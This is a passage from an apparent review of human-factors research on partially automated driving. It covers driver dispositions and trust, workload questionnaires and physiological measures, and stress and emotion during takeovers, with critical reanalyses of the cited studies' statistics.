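The two scales correlated at only 0.14, so people who are keen to use automation are not necessarily reluctant to watch it. Use and attention were also not closely linked in the Volvo trial.

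Merritt and colleagues then asked how often people would check five automated systems, including a self-driving car and the autopilot of a full passenger jet, if they were very busy. People with higher scores on the monitoring scale said they would check less often (r = −0.38). The propensity to trust machines had a weaker correlation (−0.15), and the correlations for the 1993 scale (−0.08) and the workload scale (−0.07) were not significant. The monitoring scale accounted for 14% of the variance in people's answers, and the propensity to trust machines accounted for 2%.

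This correlation is expected if narrower dispositions predict better, but the questions overlap, so part of it comes from people answering consistently. Participants also didn't monitor anything during the study. Merritt and colleagues note that people may monitor more when the danger is real, and recommend testing the scale with eye tracking. Until someone does that with drivers, a carmaker can't assume that a high scorer will look away.

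### Trust in other people

Researchers disagree about whether trust in other people carries over to machines. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two theories. The "computers are social actors" theory holds that people respond to machines much as they respond to other people, while the unique-agent hypothesis holds that people treat machines as a separate kind of thing. The positive link in the hierarchical model fits the first theory, since the second gives little reason to expect any link.

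Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, found a negative one. They recruited 30 young men from a Chinese university who had held a licence for 1.5 years on average and had never used driver assistance. The men answered questionnaires on personality, trust in other people and initial trust in automation. They then completed 60 motorway trials in a desktop simulator, with 20 in a Level 4 car, 20 driving by hand and 20 supervising a Level 2 car, always in that order.

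In each automated block, the car failed to deal with a real hazard in five trials, and the driver did not need to brake in the other 15. Under Level 2, drivers lost points for braking unnecessarily. Tang and colleagues timed each braking response from the moment an obstacle appeared. Drivers took an average of 2.60 seconds to brake when driving manually and 3.45 seconds under Level 2. The researchers used the difference between each driver's two times as a measure of how much automation slowed that driver's reactions.

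Men who trusted other people more tended to trust the automation less at first (r = −0.42) but had a larger slowdown in reaction time (r = 0.39, p = 0.035). Tang and colleagues call such drivers "wary but complacent". They interpret this to mean that these men express doubt about the automation when asked, but treat it as a teammate on the road and leave some of the work to it.

The statistical support for this is thin. With 30 drivers, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.39 runs from 0.03 to 0.66. Ranking the men, which reduces the influence of extreme scores, lowers the correlation to 0.34, and it is no longer significant. The paper's introduction predicts slower reactions, but the results section presents this analysis as exploratory. Six questionnaire scores and six measures of how drivers changed between conditions make 36 pairs. About two of these would look significant by chance,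 and four did.

One of the other three is awkward for the explanation. Psychoticism correlated 0.46 with the same reaction-time cost, and 0.45 when the men were ranked. In Eysenck's personality questionnaire, which Tang and colleagues used, psychoticism is a tendency to be tough-minded, impulsive and hostile, and does not mean mental illness. It correlated 0.19 with trust in other people. A regression containing both would give trust in other people a coefficient of

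β = (0.39 − 0.46 × 0.19) / (1 − 0.19²) = 0.31

With 30 drivers, the p-value for this coefficient is about 0.07, so trust in other people would no longer be a significant predictor. Psychoticism would be significant, with a coefficient of 0.40 and a p-value of about 0.02. It would be rash to conclude that psychoticism slows drivers down, since there is no obvious reason why impulsive men would brake late, but the data don't support an explanation based on trusting teammates any better.

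The order of conditions is another difficulty, because everyone supervised the Level 2 car last, after 40 other trials. The order alone can't create a correlation with trust in other people, since it was the same for all the men. But if those who trusted others more also tired or lost interest sooner, their slower braking at the end would look like an effect of Level 2. Level 2 also had a different display, a tablet beside the instruments on which drivers monitored the system. A conscientious driver might therefore have been looking at the tablet when an obstacle appeared.

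Slow braking is also poor evidence of complacency in this task. When driving by hand, the men braked in every trial. Under Level 2, they first had to judge whether the car would handle the situation, and they lost points if they braked unnecessarily. They braked in about eight of the 20 trials on average, but only five trials contained a real hazard, so at least three of those eight reaction times came from unnecessary braking. A man who braked late may have been deciding whether he needed to, or following the scoring rules.

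The study's other measures also show little sign of complacency. Trust in other people had almost no correlation with the change between the Level 4 and Level 2 blocks in how long drivers looked at the instruments (−0.10), how well they told real hazards from harmless events (0.05), or how quickly they braked (0.07).

The reported size of the effect doesn't add up either. Tang and colleagues give a slope of 0.60 for each standard deviation of trust in other people, which would mean 0.6 seconds if reaction times are in seconds. A slope of this kind equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the reaction-time cost. Reaction times had standard deviations of 0.68 seconds under Level 2 and 0.26 seconds by hand, and the standard deviation of a difference cannot exceed the sum of the two:

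largest possible slope = 0.39 × (0.68 + 0.26) = 0.37 seconds

It is also puzzling that men who scored higher on trust in other people trusted the car less. This contradicts the hierarchical model. In the same data, men who were more neurotic trusted other people more (r = 0.39), although anxious people might be expected to trust others less. Both results would make sense if high scores on the scale meant low trust in people. Men who distrusted people would then also have distrusted the car. This is only a conjecture, and checking it would require the raw answers, which are not public.

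Tang and colleagues suggest that cars could give more noticeable alerts to drivers who are very trusting of other people, but one uncertain correlation among 30 young men is not enough to justify that.

### Sensation seeking and locus of control

Rudin-Brown and Parker studied two other dispositions on a test track in 2004. Sensation seeking is a need for new and varied experiences and a willingness to take risks for them. Locus of control is where people believe the causes of events lie. People with an internal locus think outcomes depend mainly on what they do, while those with an external locus attribute more to luck, fate or circumstances.

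Eighteen experienced drivers followed another vehicle three times. In one drive they kept a gap of about 2 seconds themselves, and in the other two they used adaptive cruise control, set to a gap of 1.4 or 2.4 seconds. The cruise control managed speed and distance but not steering, so the automation was below Level 2. Unlike Tang and colleagues, Rudin-Brown and Parker varied the order of the conditions between drivers. They also gave the drivers a second task of finding items and measured how quickly the drivers responded to hazards.

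With cruise control on, drivers found more items per minute in a second task, but they responded to hazards more slowly and their lane position varied more. These changes were larger in people high in sensation seeking, who apparently used the attention that the system freed for the second task.

Rudin-Brown and Parker also simulated a failure of the cruise control during the drive with the longer gap. Drivers with an external locus of control intervened more slowly than those with an internal one. Someone who thinks that safety depends mostly on circumstances may see less reason to act at once. Drivers trusted the system more after using it, and the failure didn't lower their trust.

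These are among the few findings that link a disposition to a safety-related change in behaviour, and they come from a real vehicle. But 18 drivers is a very small sample for comparing personalities, since only correlations stronger than about 0.47 would be statistically significant. The drivers also still had to steer, which would have kept their attention on the road more than Level 2 automation does.

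Evidence on attitudes is inconclusive. *The leading role of personality in concerns about autonomous vehicles* cites studies in which sensation seekers were more willing to use driver assistance and automated cars. It also cites an argument that they would be less willing, because they find driving more exciting than being driven. It reports Choi and Ji's finding that people with an external locus of control were more eager to use automated vehicles.

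*Scared to Trust?* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2020) tested 47 people in highly automated driving in the Ulm simulator. Those with a more external locus of control had slightly less trust after the drive (r = −0.22), but the 95% interval runs from −0.48 to 0.07, which includes zero. Trust correlated significantly with self-efficacy, people's belief in their own ability to handle tasks (r = 0.29).

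At face value, these results suggest that people with an external locus of control are more eager to use an automated car, may trust it less, and respond later when it fails. But the results come from different people and different systems. A single study measuring all three would show whether these tendencies occur together in the same people.

### Driving skill, style, age and experience

*Behavioural adaptation to driving with an adaptive cruise control (ACC)* found that drivers' usual style was a poor guide to how their driving changed with automation. The study compared four groups who differed in how fast they said they drove and how well they said they ignored distractions, and the groups did differ in these ways in the simulator. With cruise control, drivers went faster, came closer to the vehicle in front and braked harder, and these changes were much the same in all four groups.

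*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) examined drivers' skill, style, age and experience in one analysis. Fifty-seven people each made nine takeovers in a Level 3 simulator, with seven seconds to avoid a crash ahead. A model that used only driver characteristics, including trust and attitude to risk, predicted takeover time with an average error of 1.01 seconds. Adding spare capacity, the gap between what drivers can do and what the situation demands, reduced the error to 0.90 seconds. In this second model, all ten significant predictors concerned spare capacity rather than lasting characteristics of the driver.

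That comparison favours spare capacity, because drivers rated it after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. Someone who had just reacted late would probably report having struggled. Driver characteristics were enough to predict whether drivers considered seven seconds sufficient, and neither spare capacity nor awareness of the situation improved that prediction significantly. Driver characteristics predicted less accurately how worried drivers had been about an accident, and adding spare capacity reduced the error by about a quarter.

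Age has no consistent link with trust. Nordhoff and colleagues cite studies in which trust in automated cars fell with age, rose with age or had no significant relation to it. Zoellick (2019) reports that older people had less intention to use automated vehicles, after controlling for their attitudes (β = −0.22). *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* reports that, among 277 drivers surveyed in Hefei, those under 20 were less inclined than older drivers to take over from a Level 3 car. Age may be a proxy for eyesight, driving experience or familiarity with computers, which could affect reliance in different directions.

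Experience changes with every drive, so it is not a disposition, but researchers who ignore it may mistake its effects for those of personality. In the Volvo trial, two of the three groups became much more distracted with Pilot Assist within a month. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, users and non-users of cruise control came upon a stationary vehicle in their motorway lane. Both groups had a higher risk of collision with the system on than when driving by hand, so prior experience offered no obvious protection. Their trust in the system did not influence how they drove with it.

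### Attitudes and behaviour compared

The table separates what people say about automation from what they do with it. "Intended checking" is how often people say they would check an automated system.

| Disposition or characteristic | Outcome | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust machines | Attitude: intended checking | Slightly less checking | Good for a small effect, but only in imagined situations |
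| Complacency potential, 1993 scale | Attitude: intended checking | No clear link | Weak, because the scale has no stable structure |
| Complacency potential, 2019 monitoring scale | Attitude: intended checking | Less checking | Moderate for intentions, with overlapping questions |
| Trust in other people | Attitude: trust in automated driving | More trust in one study, less in another | Contradictory |
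| Trust in other people | Behaviour: slower braking under Level 2 than by hand | Larger delay | Very weak: 30 men, exploratory analysis |
| Technology affinity | Attitude: trust in automated driving | More trust | Moderate |
| Technology affinity | Behaviour: handing control to a Level 2 car | More handovers | Suggestive: 38 drivers on real roads |
| External locus of control | Attitude: trust and willingness to use | Mixed | Weak |
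| External locus of control | Behaviour: response to a cruise control failure | Slower | Weak: 18 drivers |
| Sensation seeking | Attitude: willingness to use | Mostly more willing | Mixed |
| Sensation seeking | Behaviour: attention with cruise control on | More effort on another task, slower response to hazards | Weak: 18 drivers |
| Driving skill and style | Behaviour: driving with cruise control, takeover time | Little difference | Moderate, from simulators |
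| Higher age | Attitude: trust and intention to use | Trust mixed, intention lower | Contradictory for trust, moderate for intention |
| More experience with the system | Behaviour: distraction under Level 2 | More distraction in two of three groups | Moderate: real roads, small groups |

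## Mental workload under partial automation

Workload is the share of a driver's mental capacity that a task takes up. The rest is the spare capacity that helped predict takeover times in the experiment by Liang, Kästle and colleagues. Partial automation should reduce workload, but supervising the car could take up as much capacity as driving it.

### Demand, effort, fatigue and boredom

Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, treat workload as a ratio:

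workload = task demands / capacity available to meet them

Task demands come from the road, the traffic and the standard that drivers set themselves. Two drivers can face the same demands but have different workloads. An experienced driver keeps the car in its lane almost automatically, while a learner has to think about it.

Effort is what the driver puts in, either to do the task or to stay alert enough to do it. Fatigue builds up over hours and reduces the driver's capacity, so driving the same road uses a larger share of it after a night shift. Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of having nothing worth attending to. It often accompanies low demands, but a bored driver fighting sleep on an empty motorway may have a high workload.

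According to Wickens's multiple resource theory, seeing, hearing and touch draw on separate pools of mental capacity, as do spatial and verbal thinking, and responses by hand, foot and voice. A driver can therefore watch the road more easily while listening to the radio than while reading a message. All tasks also share one general pool, so a difficult phone call may still slow her reactions.

When demands exceed the driver's capacity, performance suffers however hard the driver tries. Too little demand can also harm performance, because attention drifts and drowsiness sets in. Drivers who notice the drowsiness may spend effort fighting it, which raises their workload even though the driving itself takes almost no effort.

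Young and Stanton proposed a further reason, that capacity itself shrinks when demands are low. A driver could then have more capacity to spare and still cope worse with an emergency. Nobody can measure capacity this directly, but suppose, using invented units, that a driver has 60 units while steering by hand and uses 40. With the automation on, supervising uses only 15 units, but capacity has shrunk to 45. The driver now has 30 units to spare instead of 20, so the trip feels easier. Then the car follows the wrong lane markings at roadworks, and dealing with that takes 50 units. The driver could have managed this while steering by hand, but after supervising doesn't have enough capacity until it recovers.

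### The NASA-TLX

The commonest way to measure workload is to ask people about it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which the US space agency introduced in 1986, has them rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100:

- mental demand, or how much thinking, deciding and looking the task required
- physical demand
- temporal demand, or time pressure
- performance, from 0 for perfect success to 100 for failure
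- effort, or how hard the person had to work to perform that well
- frustration, which includes feeling irritated or stressed

Six aspects make 15 possible pairs. For each pair, the person picks the one that contributed more to the workload. An aspect's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. The overall score is

weighted score = Σ (rating × weight) / 15

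Suppose Ines, whose trust in her car is well calibrated, fills in the questionnaire after supervising it in heavy traffic.

| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 220 | 15 | 740 |

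Ines's weighted score is 740/15, or 49.3. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives the raw TLX. Her raw score is 220/6, or 36.7, which is lower because physical demand, which she considered irrelevant, counts as much as mental demand.

The gap of almost 13 points is as large as the average effect of automation that Stapel and colleagues later found with the raw version. Comparing a weighted score from one study with a raw score from another could therefore create or hide a difference of that size. The total also does not show what made the task hard. A tedious drive can score high on frustration and a hectic one on time pressure, yet both can have the same total.

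### Questionnaires made for driving

The Driving Activity Load Index (DALI), published in 2008, replaces most of the NASA-TLX's general categories with ones specific to driving. It covers effort of attention, visual demand, auditory demand, temporal demand, interference from other tasks, and situational stress. Researchers usually average the six ratings, as in the raw TLX. Unlike the NASA-TLX, DALI can show whether a new display overloads the eyes or the ears, but it was designed for manual driving.

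Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire for Level 3 in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*. Drivers rate 19 statements from 1 to 7. The statements fall into eight groups, including safety concerns and how well the driver understands the car's decisions. Seven concern takeovers and 13 concern automated driving, with one counted in both sets. Some cover activities that a Level 2 driver should not be doing. For example, drivers rate how well they did another task while the car drove.

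Twenty-five students completed the AV-TLX after 15 minutes in a simulator, where they alternated between driving by hand and solving a puzzle on a tablet while the car drove. Their answers were consistent across the questions (Cronbach's alpha 0.86), and their total scores correlated 0.60 with their NASA-TLX scores. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is wide, from about 0.27 to 0.80. The two questionnaires' performance scores were almost unrelated, as were their time-pressure scores, which Mosaferchi and colleagues attribute to differences in what the questions ask. Everyone made the same mixed drive, so the trial did not establish whether AV-TLX scores differ between demanding and easy drives.

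The average score was about 3.2 out of 7. Mosaferchi and colleagues convert this to 45 out of 100 by dividing by 7, but the lowest possible answer is 1. By their method, a driver with the least possible workload would score 14. The correct conversion subtracts the starting point first:

(3.2 − 1) / (7 − 1) × 100 = 37

The same students averaged 41.8 on the NASA-TLX, so their corrected score on the new questionnaire is slightly lower than their NASA-TLX score, not slightly higher. The error matters more for the takeover statements, which also averaged 3.2. Mosaferchi and colleagues consider 45 similar to the 49 that another research team found for takeovers, but the corrected score is 12 points below 49.

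The published scoring key is also confusing because it reverse-scores statements that already describe a burden, such as one about physical discomfort when taking back control. If researchers follow it literally, a driver who suffered more discomfort gets a lower score. Yet the students' totals rose with their NASA-TLX scores, which suggests that Mosaferchi and colleagues scored these answers the other way round. Researchers need to establish how to score these statements before they use the AV-TLX.

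### Measuring workload during the drive

Drivers fill in these questionnaires after the event, when they may no longer clearly distinguish the hard moments from the easy ones. A detection-response task measures workload every few seconds during the drive. The driver hears a tone at irregular intervals and presses a button strapped to a finger, responding more slowly when driving leaves less spare mental capacity. According to an international standard that Stapel and colleagues cite, manual driving adds about 52 milliseconds to the response time compared with not driving, and an easy memory exercise adds another 99.

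Responding to the tones adds a little work, and other activities can hide the effect of driving. In the study by Stapel and colleagues, drivers responded about 240 milliseconds later when they were talking, but were not detectably slower when someone else in the car was talking. Drivers can also choose how much priority to give the tones, so everyone needs the same instructions.

Pupils widen when a person thinks hard, and a camera can record this without giving the driver an extra task. But pupils also respond strongly to light, so entering a tunnel may change them more than a difficult junction does. Excitement and fear widen them too.

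Mental effort tends to raise the heart rate and make the intervals between beats more even, but movement, breathing and speech also affect the heartbeat. A finger sensor may also lose contact when the driver changes grip on the wheel.

Practice also affects heart activity. Marfoglia (2020), the only participant in *The influence of take-over requests on driver workload*, completed 64 simulated takeover scenarios. Physical signs of workload declined as the experiment went on, probably because the takeovers became easier to anticipate. TLX ratings fell as the time allowed for a takeover increased, but one measure of heart-rate variability suggested that only the change from no warning to five seconds made a difference.

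Researchers measure brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. In one method, they play sounds and record the brain's response about a third of a second later. This response tends to be weaker when the driver is busy with another task. Blinks, jaw movements and drowsiness also alter the signal, and the equipment is hard to use outside a research car.

People can perform a task well even when their workload is high. In *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment* (Taylor, 2012), people operated a simulated military robot while looking out for threats. A warning beep improved their performance but also raised their ratings of effort and time pressure. Automating the robot's driving seemed to disengage them from the task. A car could similarly help its driver see more hazards while making the trip more tiring.

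### Sixteen drivers on Dutch motorways

Stapel and colleagues compared drivers' perceived workload with their measured workload on real roads in March 2017. Eight of the drivers owned Teslas and had used Autopilot, most of them daily. The other eight had never used driving automation, or even adaptive cruise control. All sixteen drove the same rented Tesla Model S by hand and with Autopilot, on a busy stretch of the Amsterdam ring road and on a quiet, straight motorway. A safety instructor sat beside the driver, and an experimenter rode along.

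Each of the four drives lasted about ten minutes, and the drivers responded to tones during the second half. They then filled in the raw TLX, a workload questionnaire. Stapel and colleagues excluded tones that sounded during lane changes or slow traffic from the analysis. Missing data reduced the group of owners to six for reaction times and seven for the questionnaire.

| Road and mode | Reaction time, owners | Reaction time, new users | Raw TLX, owners | Raw TLX, new users |
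|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, by hand | 491 ms | 460 ms | 48.3 | 42.6 |
| Busy, Autopilot | 548 ms | 532 ms | 24.3 | 42.9 |
| Quiet, by hand | 386 ms | 420 ms | 32.0 | 29.6 |
| Quiet, Autopilot | 379 ms | 451 ms | 10.2 | 24.7 |

The owners rated their workload much lower with Autopilot on, by an average of 23 points, while the new users noticed hardly any difference. Yet on average, drivers responded to the tones 38 milliseconds later with Autopilot on than when driving by hand (p = 0.006), which suggests that supervising the system attentively left them with less spare capacity.

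A delay of 38 milliseconds matters little in itself, since a car at 120 km/h covers about 1.3 metres in that time, but it suggests that the owners' sense of relief was misleading. A driver who feels that the car has freed up half her attention may turn that attention to her phone.

Most of the slowing occurred on the busy road, where Autopilot added 64 milliseconds. On the quiet road it added 13, which could easily be chance, and the owners there were slightly faster with Autopilot than without it. The difference between the roads was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065), so it remains unclear whether supervising Autopilot on an easy road takes more mental capacity than driving manually.

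Stapel and colleagues give reasons to doubt that drivers responded late because they were drowsy, which might have meant their workload was too low rather than too high. Drivers did not rate themselves as sleepier with Autopilot, their responses did not get slower over time, and the delay was larger in busy traffic, where drowsiness is least likely.

It is harder to explain why the owners felt so little of the load. Stapel and colleagues suggest that people misjudge how much mental capacity supervision takes, perhaps because watching produces no visible result. The owners may also have rated Autopilot generously because they liked their cars. They came from an online Tesla forum and scored 85% on the Jian trust questionnaire, compared with 68% for the new users. They also rated driving by hand as harder than the new users did, which accounts for part of the 23 points. The owners may have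 found it tiresome because they had grown used to assistance.

Neither the road nor the automation had a detectable effect on heart rate. The only clear trend was that new users' heart rates fell by about three beats per minute over an hour and a half, presumably as they got used to the car.

The evidence that supervision takes at least as much capacity as driving is stronger than the evidence that it takes more. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Stapel et al. (2017) found the two about equally demanding. Either result contradicts the owners' impression. But the drivers knew they were being watched and had been told to stay attentive, so neither result rules out underload during an hour alone in the car.

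### Why studies of workload disagree

Most of the evidence that automation makes driving easier comes from simulators. De Winter and colleagues' review of 32 studies, as summarised by Stapel and colleagues, found that people rated their workload 21% lower on average with automation, and 13.5% lower in conditions corresponding to Level 2. People may relax more easily in a simulator, where a crash cannot hurt anyone, than new users do on a real motorway.

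Results from real roads are mixed. In a study by Banks and Stanton, drivers new to automation rated their workload at 42% in a prototype that steered itself and 27% when driving by hand. They also had to carry out manoeuvres and answer interview questions, which may have added to the load. In a study by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, Volvo drivers with Pilot Assist on looked longer at a second task on a screen but got more of it wrong, so looking longer did not mean they had more capacity to spare.

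In *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found no significant difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and take up other activities when the system was on.

That pattern fits the results from the Netherlands better than it first appears to. The drivers in Stapel and colleagues' study had to supervise the automation properly, which is hard work. Drivers left to themselves may supervise less and use the spare capacity for something else, so their total workload stays about the same. If so, a carmaker cannot use a workload score to determine whether a driver is busy with the road or with another activity.

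Level 3 is a useful comparison because the driver is allowed to stop watching the road. Mosaferchi and colleagues cite a study by Figalová and colleagues in which people rated their workload at around 55 when driving by hand and around 30 at Level 3. Much of the relief people hope to get from automation may come only when they no longer have to supervise it.

### Who finds supervision harder

In the Dutch study, experience with the system clearly affected how hard supervision felt, but the owners were no better at responding to the tones. With eight people in each group, a difference between two averages had to be about 1.1 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a real advantage. The owners had also driven further in the past year and had chosen to buy the car.

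Following the same people as they gain experience avoids some of these problems. *The interface challenge for partially automated vehicles* (2020), a study published by Coventry University with the University of Warwick and Jaguar Land Rover, followed 44 people as they supervised a partly automated car in a simulator over three or five consecutive sessions. An eye tracker recorded which information on the displays they looked at. Both trust and workload changed significantly as people spent more time with the system.

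Workload was lower when drivers looked less at information meant for monitoring the automation. Drivers who found supervision easy may have needed the displays less, or they may have found it easy because they were supervising less. A carmaker that judged displays only by how low they kept workload might therefore choose one that encourages drivers to monitor less.

The Coventry researchers also used the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which asks how often people make mistakes at the wheel, such as missing a sign. Drivers more prone to lapses and errors tended to look at simpler information that took less thought to use. This doesn't establish that they had a higher workload, because the researchers could not compare the questionnaire results with DALI scores. They used the questionnaire only in the first part of the study and DALI only in the second, according to the contents of *Human Factors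 in Intelligent Vehicles* (2020), by Olaverri-Monreal, García-Fernández and Rossetti, where the study appeared.

The main evidence on the Big Five comes from research outside driving. In *Individual Differences In Response To Automation*, Szalma and Taylor (2011) had 161 college students look for threats on two or four displays from a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. The students had help from automation that was right either 75% or 95% of the time.

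The number of displays had the strongest influence on workload, stress and performance. Students who were more neurotic generally reported more workload and stress, and performed worse in some conditions. Students who scored higher on the other four traits generally reported less workload and stress. But most of these relations depended on the task, and some reversed. For example, students who were more extraverted or agreeable reported more frustration in some conditions and less in others.

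Results that differ between conditions are hard to trust until they are replicated, especially because Szalma and Taylor tested five traits against several kinds of workload, stress and coping. The link with neuroticism is the most believable because it was fairly general. However, the NASA-TLX asks about irritation and stress, as neuroticism questionnaires do, and this overlap may inflate the link, as overlapping questions probably did for perceived safety. If a more neurotic driver rated frustration at 50 instead of Ines's 20 and gave the same ratings otherwise, her raw TLX score would be 5 points higher even though she found the task no more mentally demanding.

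To justify a different interface for neurotic drivers, researchers would have to show that a particular design affects them differently from other drivers. A link between neuroticism and workload, even if real, would not be enough. For example, neurotic drivers might rate their workload at 50 when driving by hand and 45 under Level 2, while calmer drivers rate it at 40 and 35. Neurotic drivers would find both kinds of driving harder, but automation would lower workload by the same 5 points for both groups. Showing that a design's effect differs between people takes a much larger sample than showing that neuroticism and workload are linked.

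Szalma and Taylor thought their results supported designing automation around individual differences. Taylor's later robot experiment, which Szalma supervised, counts against this. More neurotic people again detected threats less well, but Taylor found no evidence that personality changed the effects of the different kinds of automation. However, Szalma and Teo (2012) found in *The Joint Effect Of Task Characteristics And Extraversion* that extraversion altered how features of a signal-detection task affected workload. That task resembles the watching part of a Level 2 driver's job, but it involved no car, road or risk.

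There is still too little evidence from cars themselves to say with confidence which personality traits make a Level 2 car harder to supervise. Marfoglia had planned to test whether personality affects the workload of a takeover with more than 100 participants, which would have given an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.28. The pandemic reduced the study to the self-experiment, and the question about personality went unanswered. More recent work has not answered it either, since Vasta and Biondi mainly compared driving modes, and Mosaferchi and colleagues tested a questionnaire on 25 students.

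Temporary states may matter more than personality traits. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, studied people who supervised several drones during a long, undemanding mission, which resembles an hour of motorway driving more than a short threat-detection task does. Their accuracy on the harder of the tasks declined over time, especially when the automation was unreliable. Their state predicted how well they performed, but the Big Five traits, measured beforehand, did not. People in high distress performed worse when the task was more demanding.

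## Stress, anxiety and other feelings at the wheel

Like the drone operators, drivers may perform differently depending on how they feel. Psychologists use the word "affect" for emotions and moods in general, and many describe it with two dimensions that Russell proposed in 1980. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, or activation, is how sleepy or excited the person is. Anger is unpleasant and activated, while calm is pleasant and deactivated. These two dimensions don't fully distinguish fear from anger, since both are unpleasant and activated, although a frightened driver may brake and an angry one may accelerate.

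State anxiety is tension and unease at a particular moment, whereas neuroticism is a lasting tendency to feel this way. If researchers ask the same person how anxious they feel on several days, the average reflects the lasting tendency, and each day's difference from that average reflects a passing state. In large surveys, neuroticism was only weakly linked to trust.

### Three questionnaires about feelings

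The Self-Assessment Manikin uses rows of cartoon figures instead of words. In the pleasure row the figure changes from frowning to smiling, and in the arousal row from sleepy to wide awake. A third row, for dominance, shows a tiny figure growing into a very large one, to represent how much in control the person feels. People mark a figure or the gap between two, as Betella and Verschure (2016) describe, so five figures give a nine-point scale. Researchers may rescale the marks so that 0 is neutral:

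rescaled score = (mark − 5) / 4

A mark of 7 for pleasure becomes 0.5, and a mark of 2 becomes −0.75. The method needs only three judgements. *Measuring emotion* (Bradley and Lang, 1994) compared it with an older method that needs 18. *Measuring and Manipulating Emotions*, a university textbook chapter, says that even children who cannot read can use it.

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) lists ten positive adjectives, such as "enthusiastic" and "alert", and ten negative ones, such as "nervous" and "upset". People rate each from 1 to 5, and researchers add up the two sets separately, so both scores run from 10 to 50. A driver who gives "nervous" a 4 and every other negative adjective a 1 scores only 13 for negative affect, so the total can hide the feeling that matters most in a new car. The positive adjectives mostly describe lively feelings, so a contented, relaxed driver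 can score low on both scales.

The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire was designed for people doing a task, and they fill it in before and after. It has three factors, each with four subscales:

- *Engagement* covers energy, concentration, interest in the task and the wish to do well. People rate, for example, how energetic they feel.
- *Distress* covers tension, unhappiness, anger and a lack of control or confidence. One of the feelings people rate is nervousness.
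- *Worry* covers self-consciousness, low self-esteem and distracting thoughts, such as thoughts about personal problems.

Researchers express each change in standard deviations:

change = (score after − score before) / standard deviation of the scores before

If pre-drive distress scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and Ines's score rises from 10 to 13, her change is 0.75 standard deviations.

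### Nine drivers behind a Jaguar

Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Acclimatizing to automation*, gave the Dundee questionnaire to nine employees of a large car company who drove a Tesla on British motorways. All nine had extended driver training and had driven supercars, but none had used Autopilot. Each drove out for about 32 minutes and then back, following a Jaguar at an average of 86 km/h, with a professional safety driver in the passenger seat. On one leg, they pressed a button whenever they passed under a bridge.

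The drivers found this easy. Their average NASA-TLX workload score was 19 out of 100, and the bridges barely affected it. Their average heart rate fell from 71 beats per minute on the first leg to 66 on the second. The table shows how their feelings changed from before the experiment.

| Dundee factor | After first leg | After second leg |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −0.78 | −0.32 |
| Distress | 0.38 | −0.34 |
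| Worry | −0.44 | −0.48 |

One driver, whose distress rose by 2.67, accounts for most of the increase after the first leg. Without that driver, the average increase would be 0.09. The fall after the second leg is more convincing, because all nine drivers reported less distress than they had after the first. If rises and falls were equally likely, all nine would change in the same direction in about one in 256 such studies.

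The drivers may have been getting used to Autopilot, or relaxing because the experiment was nearly over. Since nobody drove the route by hand, the study also cannot show whether automation made the trip less stressful. The drivers took over from Autopilot 13 times, six of them because it had not anticipated merging traffic, and the safety driver had to prompt them twice where two motorways join. A less experienced driver, alone in the car, might have found these moments more distressing.

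An earlier simulator study by the same team, *Effects of platooning on signal-detection performance, workload, and stress*, suggests that having to keep watch is itself stressful. Its 22 participants found riding in an automated convoy less distressing when they could do whatever they liked than when they had to look out for red cars.

### How feelings affect takeovers

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Effects of Emotional Valence and Arousal on Takeover Performance*, showed each of 32 students sad, angry, happy and calm film clips in a simulated Level 3 car, varying the order between students. Near the end of each pair of clips, the car prompted the student to take over, four seconds before it would reach a hazard such as roadworks or a cyclist. The students then rated the clips for pleasure and arousal on the Self-Assessment Manikin.

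Students took over more smoothly after clips they had rated as pleasant. Their peak acceleration averaged 4.0 m/s² if the pleasant clip was also exciting and 5.9 if it was not, compared with 6.1 and 6.6 for unpleasant clips. Feelings had no detectable effect on takeover time, which averaged less than two seconds in every condition. Du and colleagues had predicted that excitement would not affect takeover time. Excitement helps people notice a hazard sooner when they drive by hand, but a takeover request already alerts them.

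The smoother takeovers are weaker evidence than they seem because the students rated each clip after the takeover, and Du and colleagues based their analysis on these ratings instead of on which clip each student had seen. They acknowledge that someone who has just swerved hard around a cyclist may remember the clip as less pleasant. The rough takeover would then have caused the low rating.

In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023), Zieger, Dong and colleagues had 48 students write for 12 minutes about a happy memory, an angry memory or the previous day's schedule. The students then drove a simulated Level 3 car in which a small robot announced events. The three groups did not differ in takeover time. When the researchers paused the simulation and asked the students what was going on, the happy group scored 52%, compared with 71% for the neutral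 group and 72% for the angry group.

That result doesn't fit the theory that pleasant feelings broaden attention, on which Du and colleagues based their prediction. But average happiness rose only from 3.9 to 4.4 out of 7 after the happy memory, which could be chance, so the happy group may not have been much happier than the others.

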